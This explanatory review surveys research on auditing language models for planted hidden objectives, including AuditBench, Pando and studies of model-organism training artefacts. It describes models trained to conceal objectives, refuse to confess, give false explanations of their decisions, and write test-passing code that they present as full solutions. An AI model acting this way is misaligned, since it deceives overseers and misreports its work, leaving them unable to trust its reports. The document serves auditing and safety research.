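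An agent's behaviour is limited evidence of its goal. An agent that walks away from the cheese may want something else, or it may be wrong about where the cheese is. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, assuming that an internal model of the world guides the agent.

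Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, try to separate these explanations by reading the agent's beliefs. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in a text-based grid. It handled keys well when it needed one to open a door. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, which would be a proxy from its earlier training that the prompt didn't fully override.

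The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the reconstructed map, so many errors may have come from false beliefs rather than a different goal. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because any inaccurate map makes some wrong moves look right. The real grid also explained the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed map did (about 87% against 82.5%), so the map was at best a rough version of what the model believed. Preliminary attempts to change the model's moves by editing its activations mostly failed. Edits worked only when the researchers made them in every layer at once and at certain positions in the text. Single-layer edits at the kind of position the probes read had no effect.

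## Language models with planted objectives

Researchers could tell which goal a maze agent had learned by moving the cheese. But a general-purpose language model could have learned any of a vast number of objectives, and no list of test inputs would distinguish them all. To test whether auditors can still identify the right one, researchers create model organisms, which are models with a planted objective. They then check the auditors' answer against the planted objective, much as they would check a prediction against a label.

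### The 2025 hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The intended target was a helpful answer, and the proxy target was an answer that a reward model would supposedly score highly. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

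SAEs were one of several techniques in the audit. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. Unlike the researchers who removed gender features from the biography classifier, these teams did not know the proxy in advance, so the audit is better evidence that people can discover one.

The experiment was small, though, with four teams and one model, and people can't repeat it once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat it. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. For comparison, four independent attempts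 by single agents would include at least one success about 43% of the time.

In one example, interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model. Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to solving the game. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on a new model.

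### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour to some models through conversations that demonstrated it, and to others through 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then trained each model, either mildly or more strongly, not to confess, which gave four models for each behaviour.

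Most of these behaviours are oddities rather than proxy targets, but one resembles the cases described so far. When a programming problem is impossible, the model writes code that only produces the answers the tests expect, and presents it as a complete solution. Passing the tests usually goes with solving the problem, but when the problem is impossible the model can only pass the tests.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

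| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many generated texts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Completing many answers from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent reads the target's responses rather than its internals. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

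Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that use the model's internals: SAEs, two kinds of steering, the *logit lens* (which converts activations partway through the network into the words they would predict) and *activation oracles* (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models taught from documents, with the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. That average includes honesty steering, which scored 11 points below chat alone on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On models taught from conversations, success was about 34% with or without internal tools. With the stronger training against confessing, internal tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

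Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two prompting tools.

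### Evidence that did not reach the conclusion

Some tools produced relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

Agents often used a tool poorly or not at all. In two thirds of the attempts where the agent could have the model continue a plain text, the agent never did.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then spent its time investigating. Agents with summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and missed behaviours that ordinary questions would have revealed.

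Agents also failed to work out what the evidence meant. For the model that wrote code only to pass tests, SAEs revealed a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of one, and a feature's label may suggest many hypotheses. The SHIFT experiment avoided much of this difficulty because a person only had to decide whether each feature was relevant to a profession.

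A more capable agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve. But human auditors have also needed help knowing where to look. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models in which one had a hidden flaw but both performed almost identically on harmless data. For language models, they found that effective audits required some hints about the bad behaviour.

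Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can do very well at finding a planted objective when researchers supply transcripts that show it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with three planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers ranked SAE features by how differently they responded to transcripts that showed the objective and to control transcripts. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. But an auditor who already had the right transcripts could probably have noticed the dessert promotion by reading them.

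### Pando: hidden rules over ten fields

A tool may help an auditor only by revealing information that a good question would also have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to distinguish this from cases where the tool reveals something more. Of these tests, it is the closest to a dataset with several labels, because every input has ten named fields and the researchers know exactly which ones each model uses.

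In one of the three scenarios, a model decides whether to buy a car from a description with ten fields, including colour, year and horsepower. The researchers generated random decision trees and trained a separate copy of Gemma-2-2B to follow each one. A tree of depth *d* uses *d* of the fields. With a depth of two, for example, a model might buy red cars above 200 horsepower and blue cars below 150, and ignore the other fields. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of validation examples.

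They also controlled what the models would say about their decisions:

- **Faithful explanation:** the model learned to give the true reason, such as the colour and horsepower.
- **No explanation:** the model learned only to answer yes or no.
- **False explanation:** the model learned to give reasons based on a different rule that shares no fields with the true one.

With 20 models for each combination of three scenarios, four depths and three kinds of explanation, there were 720 in total.

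An auditor received ten random inputs with the audited model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool on those inputs. One language model then proposed a rule, and another used the rule to predict the audited model's decisions on 90 more inputs. In the questioning condition, the auditor received the audited model's continuation of its answer after the word "because".

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let *D* be the observed decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. For the best possible auditor,

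gain in accuracy from *W* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The right side depends on how much the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor already knows. If the tool adds 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) of information, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If a faithful explanation already gives the whole rule, the tool can add nothing.

| Information given with the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful | False |
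|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they explained themselves faithfully. When they gave no explanation or a false one, two attribution methods did better: the gradient method, applied to the words in each field, and *relevance patching*, a related way of scoring each field's contribution. Relevance patching beat asking by 3.3 points when explanations were absent and by 5.6 when they were false. SAEs, the logit lens and *circuit tracing*, which maps how features inside the model influence one another, gave no reliable advantage over the ten decisions alone.

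These accuracies understate how well the attribution methods found the right fields. For models without explanations, the F1 score for identifying the fields was 78.4 with relevance patching, compared with 61.6 from the decisions alone. But knowing the fields isn't enough to predict the decisions. A tree of depth four has 16 endings, so ten examples leave at least six unseen. If all the endings are equally common, ten random inputs cover about 48% of cases on average. An auditor who knew every field and threshold, and guessed in the remaining cases, would be right about 74% of the time. With relevance patching, accuracy at this depth was 60.8%.

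Some of the improvement was also possible without looking inside the model. A program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and let them vote scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. That roughly matches the gradient method and, for false explanations, relevance patching too. But the program was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

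### What the internal tools were reading

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues used each tool's output on 80 of the car models to score each field. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on the field, and how much more depended on whether the model's rule used it.

| Method | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
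| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE features by activation | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| SAE features by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens picked up fields the model had read, and it tended to give a field such as colour a similar score whether or not the model based its decision on colour. Probes have the same weakness, since they can find the tense of a verb in a model that doesn't use it. The SAE scores relied on features whose descriptions mentioned a field, so they could have missed relevant features whose descriptions did not.

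An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. It gained only one or two points over relevance patching, and its attempts to use SAE features didn't help.

Pando gives the auditor random inputs, which makes the task harder. An auditor who could choose the inputs could change one field at a time and see which changes affected the decision, as with the CEBaB edits to restaurant reviews. Zhong and colleagues suggest this as a next step. The task is easier in another way, because the fields have names and the rule uses at most four of them. A model that relies on something nobody has named would be harder to audit.

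### Planted flaws that are too easy to read

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted objective may not resemble one that a model acquires in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that some planted flaws are visible even when the model is processing unrelated text. They ran 33 model organisms and the original models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions:

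δ = average of (*h* after training − *h* before training).

They then added a multiple of δ to the activations while the trained model answered unrelated questions. When they asked a model with a planted love of cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to describe a "cozy cat coffee". An agent that saw such results and could question the models five times identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without such results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

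The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict the documents better by always representing cake, whatever the text is about. Consistent with this, removing the δ direction made the models worse at predicting their special training data, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted flaw as well. Ordinary training as a chat assistant left few or no such traces, so an auditor might not find any in a normal model.

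This may explain part of AuditBench's results. Its most successful tool, which had models continue plain text, worked best on models taught from documents, with success rates above 80%. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that smaller AuditBench models sometimes reproduce their training material unprompted. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI model or company from the training documents. One of the AuditBench researchers replied that the main results came from a different set of models, based on Llama, and that the training format probably explained some of the other damage. Another commenter considered most of the evidence of damage weak, but agreed that such conspicuous flaws are a problem for testing audits.

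### The same flaw trained in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues tested directly whether the training method affects how easily tools can detect a planted quirk. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used up to seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily tools could detect a quirk were therefore unlikely to come from how strongly the models expressed it.

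The differences were still large, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference. Quirks were often among the hardest to identify when the researchers had worked them into the original model's own training data instead of adding them afterwards. They were also harder to identify in models that learned them by imitating another model's answers, where activation oracles succeeded 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

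Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues had recommended, didn't reliably make quirks harder to find. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

### Planted flaws that damage the model

Wang, Bau and Wallace argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026) that careless training can also make a flaw harder to read. They retrained 80 of the Pando car models to follow the same rules, using pairs of better and worse answers instead of correct answers alone. The released models had kept only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining restored much of the chat quality and much of the resemblance in reasoning. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities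 recovered most.

Their results also suggest that some of the advantage of attribution methods over questioning, at least for models trained without explanations, may come from damage to the models' ability to answer. In one published example, a released Pando model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, while the retrained one did.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained. The rank correlation between a model's general knowledge and the logit lens's success was 0.76. They advise against mixing in general chat data unless there is another reason to, because it changed the style of the models' reasoning in every comparison. Their advice conflicts with the earlier advice to mix in as much unrelated data as possible, although the two groups were trying to prevent different kinds of artefact.

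They then planted biases in medical models. These biases are closer to the proxies that a real model might learn. One model tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, and others chose treatments or doses based on age or race. Across 163 versions, an auditing agent found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. SAEs, steering and a method related to the logit lens helped the agent find the race bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

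Models that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more about the race bias through their internals, while models that had kept more of their chat quality revealed less about the gender bias. These are correlations, so they don't show that the loss of knowledge or chat quality caused the differences. But because they run in opposite directions, it is hard to correct for unrealistic training by assuming that it always makes planted flaws too easy to detect, or always too hard.

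### Behaviour that nobody planted

Another option is to study unexpected behaviour that models already have. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated procedure called CHIVE to find such behaviour and test its causes:

1. Give a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have another language model pick out unexpected behaviour.
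3. Edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate judge check how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the inputs to *a* and *b*, without changing what the code does, it made this mistake in 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. Names and arithmetic usually agree in well-written code, as smell and taste scores do in beer reviews, but this program was a naturally occurring disagreement input.

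The researchers used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A language model read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. Some predictors could also use SAEs, activation oracles or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in words.

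None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and predictors from three companies. Claude Fable 5 also searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool but found none. The tools influenced the predictions, but the cases where they missed the cause or misled the predictor offset the cases where they helped.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tools had done better on planted flaws because they may reveal a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as cats in a conversation about physics. A natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt. The tools typically described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A smell model would pose the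 same difficulty, because when a review discusses both aroma and flavour, features for both may be active whichever one the model uses.

All three tools read activations, so the result doesn't cover other internal methods such as gradient attribution, which did better in Pando. The researchers also excluded steering and other interventions, because using them would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict.

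Training a model to predict its own behaviour was more successful. After training on thousands of these experiments, two models became much better at judging whether an edit would change their answers, including on prompts from a new source. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that saw only the conversation. The improvement probably didn't come from introspection. In a separate test, another model trained on the same data about a model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did. This training may therefore not fix the incomplete reasons that models gave for choosing hotels.

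Developers could find the cause of every behaviour in this test by editing the prompt. They need internal tools most when no prompt edit would reveal the cause, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it had silently concluded that it was in a test. Anthropic often uses these tools to evaluate new models, but for such questions it has no correct answer to check them against.
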